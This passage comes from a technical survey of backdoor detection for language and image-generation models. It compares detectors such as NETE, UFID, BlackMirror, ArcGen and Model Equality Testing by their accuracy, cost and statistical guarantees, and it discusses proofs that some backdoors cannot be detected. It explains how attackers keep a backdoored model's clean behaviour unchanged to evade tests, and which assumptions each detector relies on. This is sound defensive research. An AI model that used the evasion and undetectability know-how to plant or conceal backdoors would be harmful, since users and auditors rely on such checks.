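For a multiple-choice question, a program can check the first condition by comparing two letters. Checking the other two requires understanding the reasoning, and Li, Mao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this. They suggest that the suspect model could do it too, but that would mean trusting a model the attacker may control.

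Chain-of-Scrutiny depends heavily on its worked example. Asking only for an explanation caught about 30% of triggered questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" caught over 60% on GPT-3.5 but only 10–40% on the other models, which followed the attacker's instruction more closely. With the example, Chain-of-Scrutiny caught 79–95%, but its false-positive rate reached 60% on mathematical questions, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*.

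Ordinary mistakes probably account for many of these false alarms. A model that guesses the answer to a hard problem may get a different result when it works through the steps, and the detector flags any change. The tests were also run with a setting that adds randomness to each answer, so some answers would change even without new reasoning.

The method is best suited to questions whose answers follow from an argument. If a backdoored model recommends a particular laptop brand, it can give sensible reasons that agree with its answer. The tests also don't show how well the method works on a backdoor in the weights. Training could teach a model to produce false reasoning that matches its false answer, which would remove the contradiction between them.

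### Checking the prompt instead of the answer

NETE ignores the suspect model and looks for signs of a trigger in the prompt. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, use two small models of the defender's own. T5 replaces about 10% of the words in the prompt with others that fit the context, and does this around 50 times. A model of the GPT-2 type then calculates how probable the original and each altered version are. The basic score is

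d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(altered versions of x).

Swapping words in a natural sentence usually makes it less probable, so d is large. A sentence with a strange word or style is already improbable, so changing a few words makes less difference. NETE therefore flags prompts with a low score, after adjusting for how much the altered versions vary. The probabilities come from the defender's model, so the method works even if the suspect model returns only text.

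Peng and colleagues compared NETE with ONION, which also looks for words that make a prompt less natural. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC for each type of trigger.

| Trigger | NETE | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.65–0.83 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Added sentence | 0.71–0.80 | 0.60–0.77 |
| Unusual grammar | 0.89–0.98 | 0.71–0.95 |
| Literary or formal style | 0.66–0.96 | 0.34–0.88 |
| Triggers from five attacks on large language models | 0.72–0.99 | 0.49–0.81 |

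NETE did best when the trigger affected the whole text, for example by turning it into poetry. For the sleeper-agent attack, its AUC was only 0.74, compared with 0.72 for ONION and 0.73 for simply measuring how probable the prompt was, so the 50 altered versions added almost nothing there.

A score also needs a threshold. Peng and colleagues set theirs at the average score of 200 prompts with rare-word triggers, then applied it to the other trigger types. NETE then averaged 0.77, against 0.76 for ONION, so most of its advantage disappeared. If the scores are spread evenly around the threshold, about half of rare-word triggers will also score above it and go undetected.

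NETE does not examine the suspect model's behavior, so it cannot distinguish a trigger from writing that is merely unusual. It could flag a question written in verse even if the model is clean. A trigger made of common words in a natural sentence is also hard for it to detect. However, NETE does not depend on what the backdoor makes the model produce, so it can be useful when the defender does not know what a backdoored answer would look like.

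### When to compare strings and when to compare meaning

A string rule can find a fixed target even if it is a small part of a long answer. An embedding describes the answer as a whole, so one malicious link at the end of 300 words of good advice may hardly change the embedding. In the image tests, a small patch in an otherwise normal picture likewise barely affected the similarity scores.

If the attacker varies the wording, a defender needs to compare meanings. An encoder could group differently worded sentences that praise the same politician, but it is less suitable when a single word, such as "unsafe", decides whether an answer is harmful. A judge that reads the answer should work better in that case, as long as it can detect the harm.

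Some backdoor targets, such as option C or a recommendation for a well-known product, are normal answers that are suspicious only in context. A word list or an embedding of a single answer can't show that the answer is wrong, so the defender has to know the right answer, compare many answers, or compare the service with a trusted copy of the model.

The table sorts the detectors by what they need. Self-feeding and ICLScan can work with a string rule alone, but only if the defender can say what a malicious answer would contain. BAIT avoids that requirement by using token probabilities.

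| Detector | Needs from the suspect model | Trained model of its own | Clean baseline or examples | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding | Text | None | None | Words to search for |
| ICLScan | Text | None if a string rule can recognise the target | Normal worked examples | Type of target |
| Sentence-BERT drift and canaries | Text | Sentence encoder | Safe answers from the model | None |
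| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Text | Language model as judge | One worked example | None, but the answer must follow from reasoning |
| CodeScan | Text | Language model as judge | Clean programming prompts | Type of security flaw |
| NETE | Nothing, as it reads the prompt | GPT-2-type model and T5 | None, but known triggers to set the threshold | None |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | None | 20 clean prompts | None, but the wording must be nearly fixed |

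## What do the two kinds of detector cost to run?

The cost of a detector comes from generating extra outputs from the suspect model, scoring them, obtaining clean data to set a threshold, any training, and handling false alarms. For most of the detectors described so far, generating the extra outputs takes far more computing than scoring them, so using an encoder instead of a fixed formula to score them makes little difference to the total cost.

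### Extra outputs

UFID generates five images per request by default, whether it compares them with SSIM or CLIP. The user needs one of the five anyway, so the detector adds four. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that UFID adds 200 denoising steps, or 50 for each extra image. Two detectors that read a diffusion model's internal values need only seven or eight steps.

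Guan and colleagues report that UFID only slightly increases the running time on Stable Diffusion, because modern samplers can finish an image in about 25 steps. Fewer steps shorten the wait, but they also reduce the computation for the user's own image, so the five images together still take about five times as much computation as one. A service with idle processors can generate the five images in parallel, and the user will hardly notice the delay. At full capacity, the same hardware would handle only about a fifth as many requests.

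A defender who controls the number of steps could use fewer for the variants, which would make them rougher. If the user's image takes 50 steps and each of the four variants takes 10, the variants add 40 steps instead of 200. Rough images may be more or less alike than finished ones, so the detector would need a separate threshold for them.

Text detectors can save more by cutting answers short. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector that asks a language model a fixed question, both alone and with the user's input attached, and compares the two sets of answers. The defender can store the answers to the question alone and reuse them until the model changes. When the user's input is attached, the detector samples only the first ten tokens of each answer. Ten samples add 100 tokens, a fifth of the length of a 500-token answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten samples took 0.67 seconds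 as a batch and 2.78 seconds one after another. Batching works well because all ten samples share a prompt. A text version of UFID would gain less from batching, since each of its variants has a different prompt.

### Scoring

Zanbaghi and colleagues timed their Sentence-BERT detector on a T4, a small data-centre GPU. The language model took 450 ms to answer, the encoder took 8 ms to embed the answer, and the comparison took 2 ms. Scoring added about 2.2% to the response time. They also report an overhead of less than 0.5%, which would be right only if the model took more than two seconds to answer.

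The canary questions probably take longer to run than the encoder. The model that answers them has 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, or 16 GB of weights, and a T4 GPU can read at most about 320 GB a second. Each token therefore takes at least 50 ms, so even a one-word reply takes longer than the embedding and comparison together. Replacing the encoder with a string rule would save at most 10 ms per answer.

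The same is true of images. SSIM needs less arithmetic than CLIP, but a modern GPU can run either in a fraction of a second. UFID, by contrast, took about 24 seconds per prompt when Li and colleagues ran it on two RTX 3090 graphics cards. Dropping the encoder mainly saves the defender from having to obtain a suitable one, store it and check that it works on the kind of image in question.

### The cost of BlackMirror's queries

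Li and colleagues argue that BlackMirror's scoring takes less computation than UFID's. They count N(N − 1) comparisons for UFID with N images, or 20 for five images, and an average of 3.14 queries to BlackMirror's vision-language model.

Neither count measures the work well. UFID needs only ten comparisons, one for each pair of images. Each embedding has 512 numbers, so all ten comparisons take fewer than 8,000 multiplications, including those needed to calculate lengths. The 3.14 is the number of suspicious objects. BlackMirror checks each object in all five new images, which takes about 16 queries.

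By a rough estimate, one query to BlackMirror's vision-language model takes about 100 times as many multiplications as encoding five images with CLIP. A transformer does about one multiplication per parameter for each token it processes. CLIP's image encoder has about 88 million parameters and treats an image as 50 tokens, so five images take 22 billion multiplications. BlackMirror's model has 7 billion parameters, so one query takes 2.1 trillion if the image and question come to 300 tokens.

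| Scoring method | Approximate multiplications |
|---|---|
| SSIM, ten pairs of 512 × 512 images | 1.5 billion |
| CLIP, five embeddings and ten comparisons | 22 billion |
| BlackMirror, 16 queries | 34 trillion |

BlackMirror's queries therefore need around 1,500 times as much arithmetic as UFID's scoring. Processing each image once and reusing the result for several questions would lower the ratio, but it would still be in the hundreds. BlackMirror also has to list the objects in the first image five times and match their names with a language model.

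Even so, Li and colleagues measured an average of 25.48 seconds per prompt for BlackMirror and 23.96 for UFID, a difference of only 6.3%. Their practical conclusion is roughly right, but only because generating the images takes most of the time in both methods. The queries do add time. Keeping only objects that appear in at least three of the five lists left fewer to check and cut about four seconds per prompt.

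The 6.3% may also understate the difference at default settings, where BlackMirror needs six images (the original and five new ones) and UFID needs five. An extra image would take four to five seconds, longer than the measured gap of 1.5 seconds, so Li and colleagues probably gave both detectors the same number of images.

BlackMirror also needs much more memory. Its two models together have about 15 billion parameters, which take up 30 GB at 16-bit precision, more than one RTX 3090 can hold. CLIP needs about 0.3 GB, and SSIM needs no model.

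BlackMirror could save time by stopping early. It can rarely stop before making any new images, because 93% of clean prompts show some difference at first. But in the dog-to-cat test on BadT2I, the false-positive rate was 25% after one new image, 21% after two, and 18% after three or four. If BlackMirror made the images one at a time and stopped once every difference had clearly disappeared, a clean prompt would need about 1 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 1.8 new images on average, instead of five. Prompts that needed all five would take longer, though, because the images could no longer be made in parallel.

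### Clean data

Setting a threshold usually takes little computing. UFID's 20 clean images take as much computing as the extra images for five requests. Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 short safe answers, four to each of ten canary questions, as well as the safe answers for the drift test. *Backdoor Sentinel* requires 500 clean samples.

Making sure the samples are clean is harder. The provider can vouch for them but may be the party under suspicion. The defender also has to repeat the work whenever the provider changes the model, since the new model's outputs may be more or less varied.

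Clean samples can also serve as training data. Li, Liu and colleagues train a small model to predict how an image normally changes from one denoising step to the next, and flag prompts for which the prediction is poor. This method needs white-box access but no examples of backdoors.

### Detectors trained on example models

The detectors that take the most resources to build learn from large collections of clean and backdoored models. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one such detector, ArcGen, on 16,896 models. All of them were image classifiers, so the results don't show how well the approach works on generators.

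ArcGen works in four steps:

1. The defender trains clean and backdoored classifiers with several architectures (network designs).
2. ArcGen sends each classifier the same set of query images and records the probability it gives to each class.
3. A small network turns these probabilities into features. Its training removes clues to the architecture and brings together the features of models that have the same backdoor but different architectures.
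4. Another small network learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their features.

Training also adjusts the query images to better reveal backdoors. To check a new classifier, the defender sends it the final images and runs the two small networks on its outputs.

The third step addresses a weakness of earlier detectors, which can perform much worse on architectures that weren't used to train them. On traffic-sign classifiers with BadNets backdoors, one of these detectors, MNTD, had an AUC of 0.97 for a simple network used in its training but only 0.57 for MobileNetV2, which was not. ArcGen scored 0.99 and 0.94 on the same two architectures, but only 0.62 on EfficientNetB0, which was also absent from its training.

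For each dataset of small images, Yang and colleagues trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures, or 1,536 in total. Each model took 15 minutes to train, so the full set took 48 hours on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. Training ArcGen took another 3.5 hours, compared with half an hour for MNTD. Yang and colleagues argue that ArcGen needs less computation in the long run because MNTD has to be retrained for each new architecture.

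For larger photographs from ImageNet, ArcGen cut the collection to 384 example models because of the training time. It also used only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the example models were trained on a different ten classes from the suspect models, ArcGen's AUC on three vision transformers with BadNets backdoors fell from 0.80–0.88 to 0.73–0.81. A suspect model with a different number of classes requires a new detector.

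#### What a version for generators would need

Planting the backdoors would not be the main expense. Li, Liu and colleagues note that BadT2I needs only a few fine-tuning steps, and Guan and colleagues note that Personalization needs only three to five images. A defender could fine-tune copies of existing generators. The clean generators would also need ordinary fine-tuning, or the detector might learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of backdoors.

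Running the generators during training would take much more computation. A classifier answers a query in one pass, but a diffusion model needs dozens of steps. Yang and colleagues' compute estimate assumes 300 rounds of training, each of which uses every example model. If an image takes five seconds on one GPU, sending a single query to 1,536 generators takes 2.1 hours, and 300 rounds take about 27 days. Eight GPUs would reduce this to 3.3 days for one query, or 33 days for ten. Adjusting the queries would take even longer, because the training program would have to trace the effect of each change through all the denoising steps.

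The detector would also need an encoder to turn images or text into features, because a generator does not return a fixed list of class probabilities. The examples would have to cover many more kinds of target. A detector trained on backdoors that replace objects might miss one that changes the style, and testing this would require still more models.

### False alarms

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 10 of which contain a trigger. A detector with 95% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, close to BlackMirror's averages, catches nine or ten attacks and raises about 15,000 false alarms. The table compares this with other detectors. The first row uses UFID's averages from the same tests, and the last three describe hypothetical detectors.

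| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 49% false positives | 8 | 49,000 | 6,100 |
| 95% recall, 15% false positives | 9.5 | 15,000 | 1,580 |
| Two independent checks at 95% and 15%, both of which must flag the prompt | 9 | 2,250 | 250 |
| 95% recall, 1% false positives | 9.5 | 1,000 | 106 |
| 70% recall, 0.1% false positives | 7 | 100 | 15 |

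At 30 seconds per alarm, a person would need 125 hours to review the alarms in the second row and 19 hours for those in the third. If nobody reviews them, false alarms would block honest users. UFID returns a warning in place of the image, so at BlackMirror's false-positive rate it would refuse about one in seven of them. Each time a refused user tries again, the service has to generate another full set of images.

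A second check adds little computing because it runs only on flagged prompts. At five new images per flagged prompt, it would add 75,000 images to the 500,000 that BlackMirror had already made. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two runs of BlackMirror would share mistakes, because both would flag the same harmless patterns in the generator's images. A better second check might give the prompt to a trusted model. If the trusted model's image differs from the prompt in the same way, the difference is probably not a sign of a backdoor.

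A stricter threshold can also reduce false alarms, but small tests can't show by how much. Against Personalization, raising BlackMirror's threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the false-positive rate from 19% to zero without lowering recall. These percentages are consistent with a test of 27 clean cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 10%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in this example.

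A detector with 95% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a defender would have to run about 31,500 clean prompts without a false alarm, which would take nine days at BlackMirror's speed.

### Checking every request or auditing once

At 25 seconds per prompt, a machine like the one Li and colleagues used can check about 3,400 prompts a day. A service that checked all of its 100,000 daily requests would need about 30 of these machines, compared with five or six to generate the images without a detector. In the example with 10 triggers, BlackMirror would make around 53,000 extra images for each attack it caught.

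An audit before deployment takes a fixed amount of computation. Self-feeding with 20 starting prompts needs at most 200 answers. BAIT needs more. With LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 clean prompts, its first step alone requires 640,000 single-token predictions, as many tokens as 1,280 answers of 500 tokens, not counting the prompts. An audit that generated 10,000 images would take as much computation as the extra images UFID generates for 2,500 requests. Even ArcGen's example models took only about as much GPU time as running BlackMirror on 27,000 prompts.

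On a busy service, an audit is therefore much cheaper. However, the auditor has to find the backdoor without an attacker supplying the trigger, and the number of queries this takes depends on how rare the trigger is. An audit also covers only the version tested, so a customer who uses a model through an API would need a new one after every update, including unannounced updates.

Who pays for detection also depends on who runs it. If the service checks every request, it pays for the hardware, and honest users wait longer and are sometimes refused. A customer who runs UFID through another company's API pays that company, whose model is under suspicion, for five images instead of one.

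One party pays for an audit, but everyone who later uses the model benefits. A single user who downloads a model has little reason to pay for a thorough audit, but a repository could spread the cost over thousands of downloads. *Backdoor Sentinel* proposes that the provider supply clean prompts and records of the model's noise predictions, that an outside auditor analyse them, and that the provider pay for any repair. This would save the auditor the cost of generating images, but it depends on the provider handing over genuine records.

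## What can either kind of detector guarantee?

A detector that did well in tests may still fail on an untested model or attack. A mathematical guarantee could cover such cases, as long as its assumptions hold. Either kind of detector can provide a useful guarantee against false alarms. Guaranteeing against missed backdoors is harder, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test based on outputs alone.

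### What UFID's theorem proves

Guan and colleagues support UFID with a theorem about unconditional diffusion models. They make two main assumptions:

- Clean images follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around one average image, with every pixel varying independently. Triggered images follow another Gaussian distribution around an average of their own.
- The variance of the clean images, C, exceeds the variance of the triggered images, B, by at least ρ². Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and ρ² is the factor by which UFID's added noise multiplies the variance of the starting noise.

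They first derive that the added noise divides the variance of the generated images by ρ², for clean and triggered images alike. The theorem then follows in one line:

C/ρ² − B/ρ² = (C − B)/ρ² ≥ ρ²/ρ² = 1.

The conclusion is the assumed gap divided by ρ². The proof sets ρ² to 2, so a gap of 2 before the perturbation becomes a gap of 1 afterwards. Under these assumptions, UFID's noise brings the two variances closer together and leaves their ratio unchanged. The theorem assumes that clean images are already more varied before the perturbation, so it doesn't show that a small perturbation alters them much more than triggered ones, which is the idea Guan and colleagues offer it to support.

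The numbers don't match the method either. UFID multiplies its added noise by 0.01, which makes ρ² about 1.0001, not 2. The required gap is also impossible when pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they normally do in DDPM, because values in that range cannot have a variance above 1. The second problem is easy to fix, since any positive gap stays positive after division.

Guan and colleagues then show that two clean images are further apart, on average, than two triggered ones. For Gaussian images, this again restates the assumption. The average distance between two independent images is their standard deviation times a constant that depends only on the number of pixel values, so the group with the larger variance always has the larger average distance. But the images UFID compares are not independent, because all five start from nearly the same noise.

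The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. Neither version of UFID uses it, and it can disagree with SSIM, as two pairs of four-pixel patches show.

| First patch | Second patch | Euclidean distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 200, 200) | (90, 90, 240, 240) | 80 | 0.96 |
| (115, 115, 135, 135) | (135, 135, 115, 115) | 40 | −0.55 |

The first pair is twice as far apart in Euclidean distance but much more similar according to SSIM. A result about Euclidean distance therefore does not apply to SSIM without further assumptions. It does not apply to the cosine similarity of embeddings either, because that depends on the encoder, which the theorem does not include.

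A theorem that covered only averages would not limit errors, even if it were about the right measure. When BadT2I turned dogs into cats, the average similarities were in the order that UFID requires, but the individual scores overlapped far too much to be useful.

### Limiting false alarms

A defender can limit false alarms without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose the defender scores n clean inputs and uses the highest score as the threshold. If the score of a new clean input comes from the same process as the others, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new score therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). The probability can be lower because ties don't raise an alarm. With 20 clean inputs, the expected false-positive rate is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%.

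The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds equally for SSIM, CLIP or a count of matching words. A better encoder may catch more triggers, but it does not strengthen this guarantee.

The 4.8% is an average over all the sets of 20 inputs the defender might have picked, and an unlucky set can give a much worse threshold. The true false-positive rate exceeds a value q only if all n scores fall below the top fraction q of clean scores, which happens with a probability of at most (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 20, this bound is 5% when q is 13.9%, so up to about one threshold in 20 could have a false-positive rate above 13.9%.

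| Clean inputs used for the threshold | Expected false-positive rate, at most | Limit that holds for 95% of thresholds | Expected false alarms per 100,000 clean requests, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% | 4,762 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 990 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 332 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 33 |

A defender with more clean inputs can also set the threshold below the highest score. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, the expected false-positive rate is at most k/(n + 1). The highest of 19 scores and the fifth highest of 99 both give 5%, but with 99 scores the actual rate varies less than half as much from one sample of clean inputs to another.

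#### Why UFID's threshold doesn't qualify

UFID calculates its 20 calibration scores by comparing images from unrelated inputs, but it calculates the scores it later checks by comparing images from variants of a single input. Because of this difference, the 1/(n + 1) limit does not apply.

If the recall figures for the Mickey Mouse test are averages over clean and triggered inputs, and the errors were false alarms, the nine encoders flagged between 10% and 64% of clean inputs, and SSIM flagged 8%. All of these rates are above 4.8%.

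If UFID scored each of the 20 clean inputs with its own four variants, the guarantee would apply, provided that the clean inputs resemble what users will send. A threshold based on short English captions may not work for long Japanese prompts.

A detector can meet the guarantee without catching anything. Suppose a text detector scores answers by how often they match exactly, and one of the 20 clean prompts is "What is 5 plus 3?". If all the answers to that prompt are "8", the threshold is set at the maximum possible score. No later input can exceed it, so the detector never raises an alarm, and its false-positive rate and recall are both zero.

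#### What 20 clean trials can show

The same formula applies when a defender tests a finished detector. If its true false-positive rate is q, the chance of no false alarms in 20 independent trials is (1 − q)²⁰. That is 5% when q is 13.9%, so a perfect result in 20 trials can rule out only rates above 13.9% with 95% confidence. Zanbaghi and colleagues got this result with a Sentence-BERT detector, on 20 safe answers to only five questions. If the detector tends to be right or wrong on all answers to the same question, the evidence is closer to five independent trials, which can rule out only rates above 45%.

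### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply a test with a controlled false-alarm rate to a whole language model, to check whether an API serves the model its provider advertises. They designed it to detect undisclosed changes, such as compression that makes a model cheaper to run, and did not try it on backdoors. But planting a backdoor also changes a model, so the test might detect one.

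The method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could come from the same source. It has four steps:

1. The defender chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the API, and as many from a trusted reference copy.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the defender counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. This is Hamming distance in reverse, counting matches instead of differences.
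3. The defender adds the average count for pairs of reference answers to the average for pairs of API answers, then subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs.
4. The defender pools all the answers, randomly relabels them as "reference" or "API", and repeats step 3 many times. If the real result is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the defender concludes that the two models differ.

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two API answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match in only 7. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 7 = 10. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be close to 12 and the result would be close to 0.

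The shuffling controls false alarms because, when both sets of answers come from the same source, the labels carry no information and the real result has about a 5% chance of being in the top 5%. Gao and colleagues also calculated the cut-off by repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference model. In simulations with eight models, their test wrongly rejected an unchanged model 4–7% of the time.

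This guarantee about the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how the defender compares the answers, so edit distance or an encoder could replace the count in step 2. But the choice strongly affects what the test detects. When Gao and colleagues compared the original Llama-3 8B with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, the test detected the difference 93% of the time when it counted matching positions, but only 15% of the time with edit distance.

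Counting matches by position can also miss differences between models. Suppose one model answers "yes, sir" half the time and "no, madam" the other half, while a second model answers "yes, madam" half the time and "no, sir" the other half. Each word appears in its position equally often for both models, so the test cannot tell them apart however many answers it collects.

#### The reference has to be trustworthy and comparable

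For an open-weight model, the defender can run the published weights as a reference. Gao and colleagues did this for four Llama models and found that answers from 11 of 31 commercial services were distributed differently from the reference answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. However, if the published weights already contain the backdoor, the service's answers will match the reference answers. A closed model has no independent copy, so an auditor can compare a reseller with the original vendor's API but has nothing to compare the vendor with. Comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones shows only whether the service has changed.

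The defender also has to run the reference in the same way as the service. Many providers add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts caused Model Equality Testing to reject honest providers 67% of the time. The statistical guarantee still held, because the answers really did have a different distribution. But it protects only providers whose answers have the same distribution as the reference's, and a provider can serve the same model without meeting that condition.

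Wang and colleagues reduced the rate to 7% by comparing a model's choices of software tools rather than its text. A system prompt changes a model's wording more easily than its choice between, say, two calendar programs. Their method uses the same kind of shuffling test and also needs a trusted reference.

#### A trigger that is not among the prompts

Model Equality Testing can detect side effects of training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then compared it with the original on prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. After one pass of fine-tuning through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor might leave similar traces on ordinary prompts.

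The test cannot tell a backdoor from a harmless change. A careful attacker can also reduce the traces by training the model to keep its original answers whenever the trigger is absent. Known attacks on diffusion models do this for images by including a clean-input term in training. If the answers to the test prompts have exactly the same distribution as before, the test flags the backdoored model no more often than an unmodified one. More samples won't help, because the difference appears only on prompts that contain the trigger.

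### The chance of meeting a trigger

Suppose a defender without a reference copy sends random prompts to a model in the hope of setting off its backdoor. Each prompt does so with probability p. A single prompt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, the defender needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of success. The table applies this to a language model with 32,000 possible tokens, where the defender ends each prompt with random tokens.

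| What sets off the backdoor | Chance per prompt | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A topic found in 1% of prompts | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| One particular token at the end | 1 in 32,000 | 96,000 |
| Two particular tokens in order | 1 in 1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Three particular tokens in order | 1 in 33 trillion | 98 trillion |

At 1,000 prompts a second, the search for a two-token trigger would take about five weeks, and the search for a three-token trigger about 3,100 years. A trigger that works anywhere in the prompt is easier to find, because a prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains almost 1,000 sequences. This would shorten the three-token search to about three years.

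The formula holds only if the detector recognises the target whenever it appears. If the detector recognises it with probability r, p × r replaces p. An encoder that recognises the target 90% of the time would need half as many prompts as a string rule that recognises it 45% of the time, but for a three-token trigger it would still need trillions.

If an audit of 3,000 random prompts produces nothing suspicious, the defender can be 95% confident that p, the share of such prompts that reveal a backdoor, is below about 0.1%. Users would rarely run into an accidental fault that uncommon. The result is much less reassuring about a backdoor, because the attacker can send the trigger every time.

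Defenders can do better by searching more cleverly. Self-feeding and BAIT, for example, depend on traces the attack leaves in the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient black-box test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor need not leave any such traces that a defender could use. For any training procedure, an attacker can produce a model with two properties:

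- Anyone with a secret key can slightly change any input so that the model gives an output of the attacker's choice.
- No efficient algorithm that can only query the model can tell it from an honestly trained one.

Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate such a function quickly but cannot feasibly reverse it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" means that the defender's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to find.

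The definition of undetectability also covers a defender who makes mistakes. For every efficient test,

|P(test flags an honest model) − P(test flags a backdoored model)|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. The first probability is the test's false-positive rate, and the second is its recall. A test that flags 5% of honest models therefore also flags almost exactly 5% of the backdoored ones. Since this holds at any threshold, the AUC is almost exactly 0.5, the same as for guessing.

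Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that without the key it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. So a clean copy for comparison would not help a defender who can only send queries.

#### An encoder sees the same outputs

This limit also applies to a trained encoder, even though it can recognise similarities that a fixed formula misses. The encoder calculates its score from the suspect model's outputs, so sending the queries, collecting the outputs, running the encoder and comparing the score with a threshold together form one algorithm with query access. If each step is efficient, the whole algorithm is efficient, and the theorem rules out any such algorithm that can separate backdoored models from honest ones.

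Suppose a defender sends the same 10,000 prompts, with the same random starting noise, to an honest image generator and a backdoored one. If none of the prompts triggers the backdoor, both generators return the same pictures. CLIP produces the same embeddings for both sets, and SSIM produces the same scores. A larger encoder, a vision-language model or a panel of several detectors would also receive identical pictures. The amount of training data the encoder had makes no difference, unless that data included information about the secret key.

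An encoder can still be better than a formula at finding other backdoors. The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that today's attacks use them. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training on poisoned examples, which can change a model's ordinary behaviour enough for a method such as BAIT to detect.

#### How far the theorem reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result for models that return one of two labels or a single number, not for generators. The reasoning should carry over to generators, because it depends mainly on how hard it is to find an input that triggers the backdoor, not on the form of the output. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but they needed further cryptographic assumptions and describe their constructions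 as purely theoretical.

Token probabilities would not remove the limit, because an attacker can leave them unchanged too on every input without the trigger. Access to the weights does not always help either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class of deep networks, backdoored and clean models can be nearly indistinguishable even to someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power.

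Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical problem and prove that detection without assumptions about the attacker is impossible, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. They conclude that every working detector must rely on some such assumption, whether or not its designers state it. UFID relies on triggered images resembling one another, and BlackMirror relies on the backdoor adding or removing something on its list. Each detector's success depends on the attacker behaving as its designers expected. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

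### What changes when the attacker uses the trigger

The theorem about black-box tests applies to a defender who must choose the test inputs, as an auditor does. A filter that runs while the model is in use receives both the attacker's triggered input and the model's response. If a prompt about a boat produces a blue-eyed bird, the mismatch is visible even if the audit missed the trigger.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study detection during use for this reason. They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

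1. The attacker chooses a normal function and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of these inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker creates a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

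The choice in the second step must be random because attackers who could choose the trigger could too easily make the two cases look alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. If d is 1,000, for example, the backdoor has to affect far fewer than one input in 1,000. The defender learns from a small random sample what the answer to the suspicious input should be, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the function's answer, the defender rejects the input. The samples have to be small so that few of them include other inputs the attacker has altered.

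With limited computing power, whether a backdoor can be detected depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is possible for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, efficient detection is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which is broad enough to include neural networks. Detection during use therefore has no general guarantee either, although there is no general proof that it must fail for the models people actually build.

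The defender in this game has a complete description of the function, which a black-box filter lacks. Christiano and colleagues cite related work on defenders who can only query a model. Those defenders can efficiently work out a trustworthy answer to a given input, but so far only for simple functions, such as almost linear ones.

A filter for a generator has to decide whether an output is suspicious without a formula for the correct output. The choice between a trained encoder and a model-free measure matters again, because a triggered output differs from a normal one.

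#### Removing the effect without detecting it

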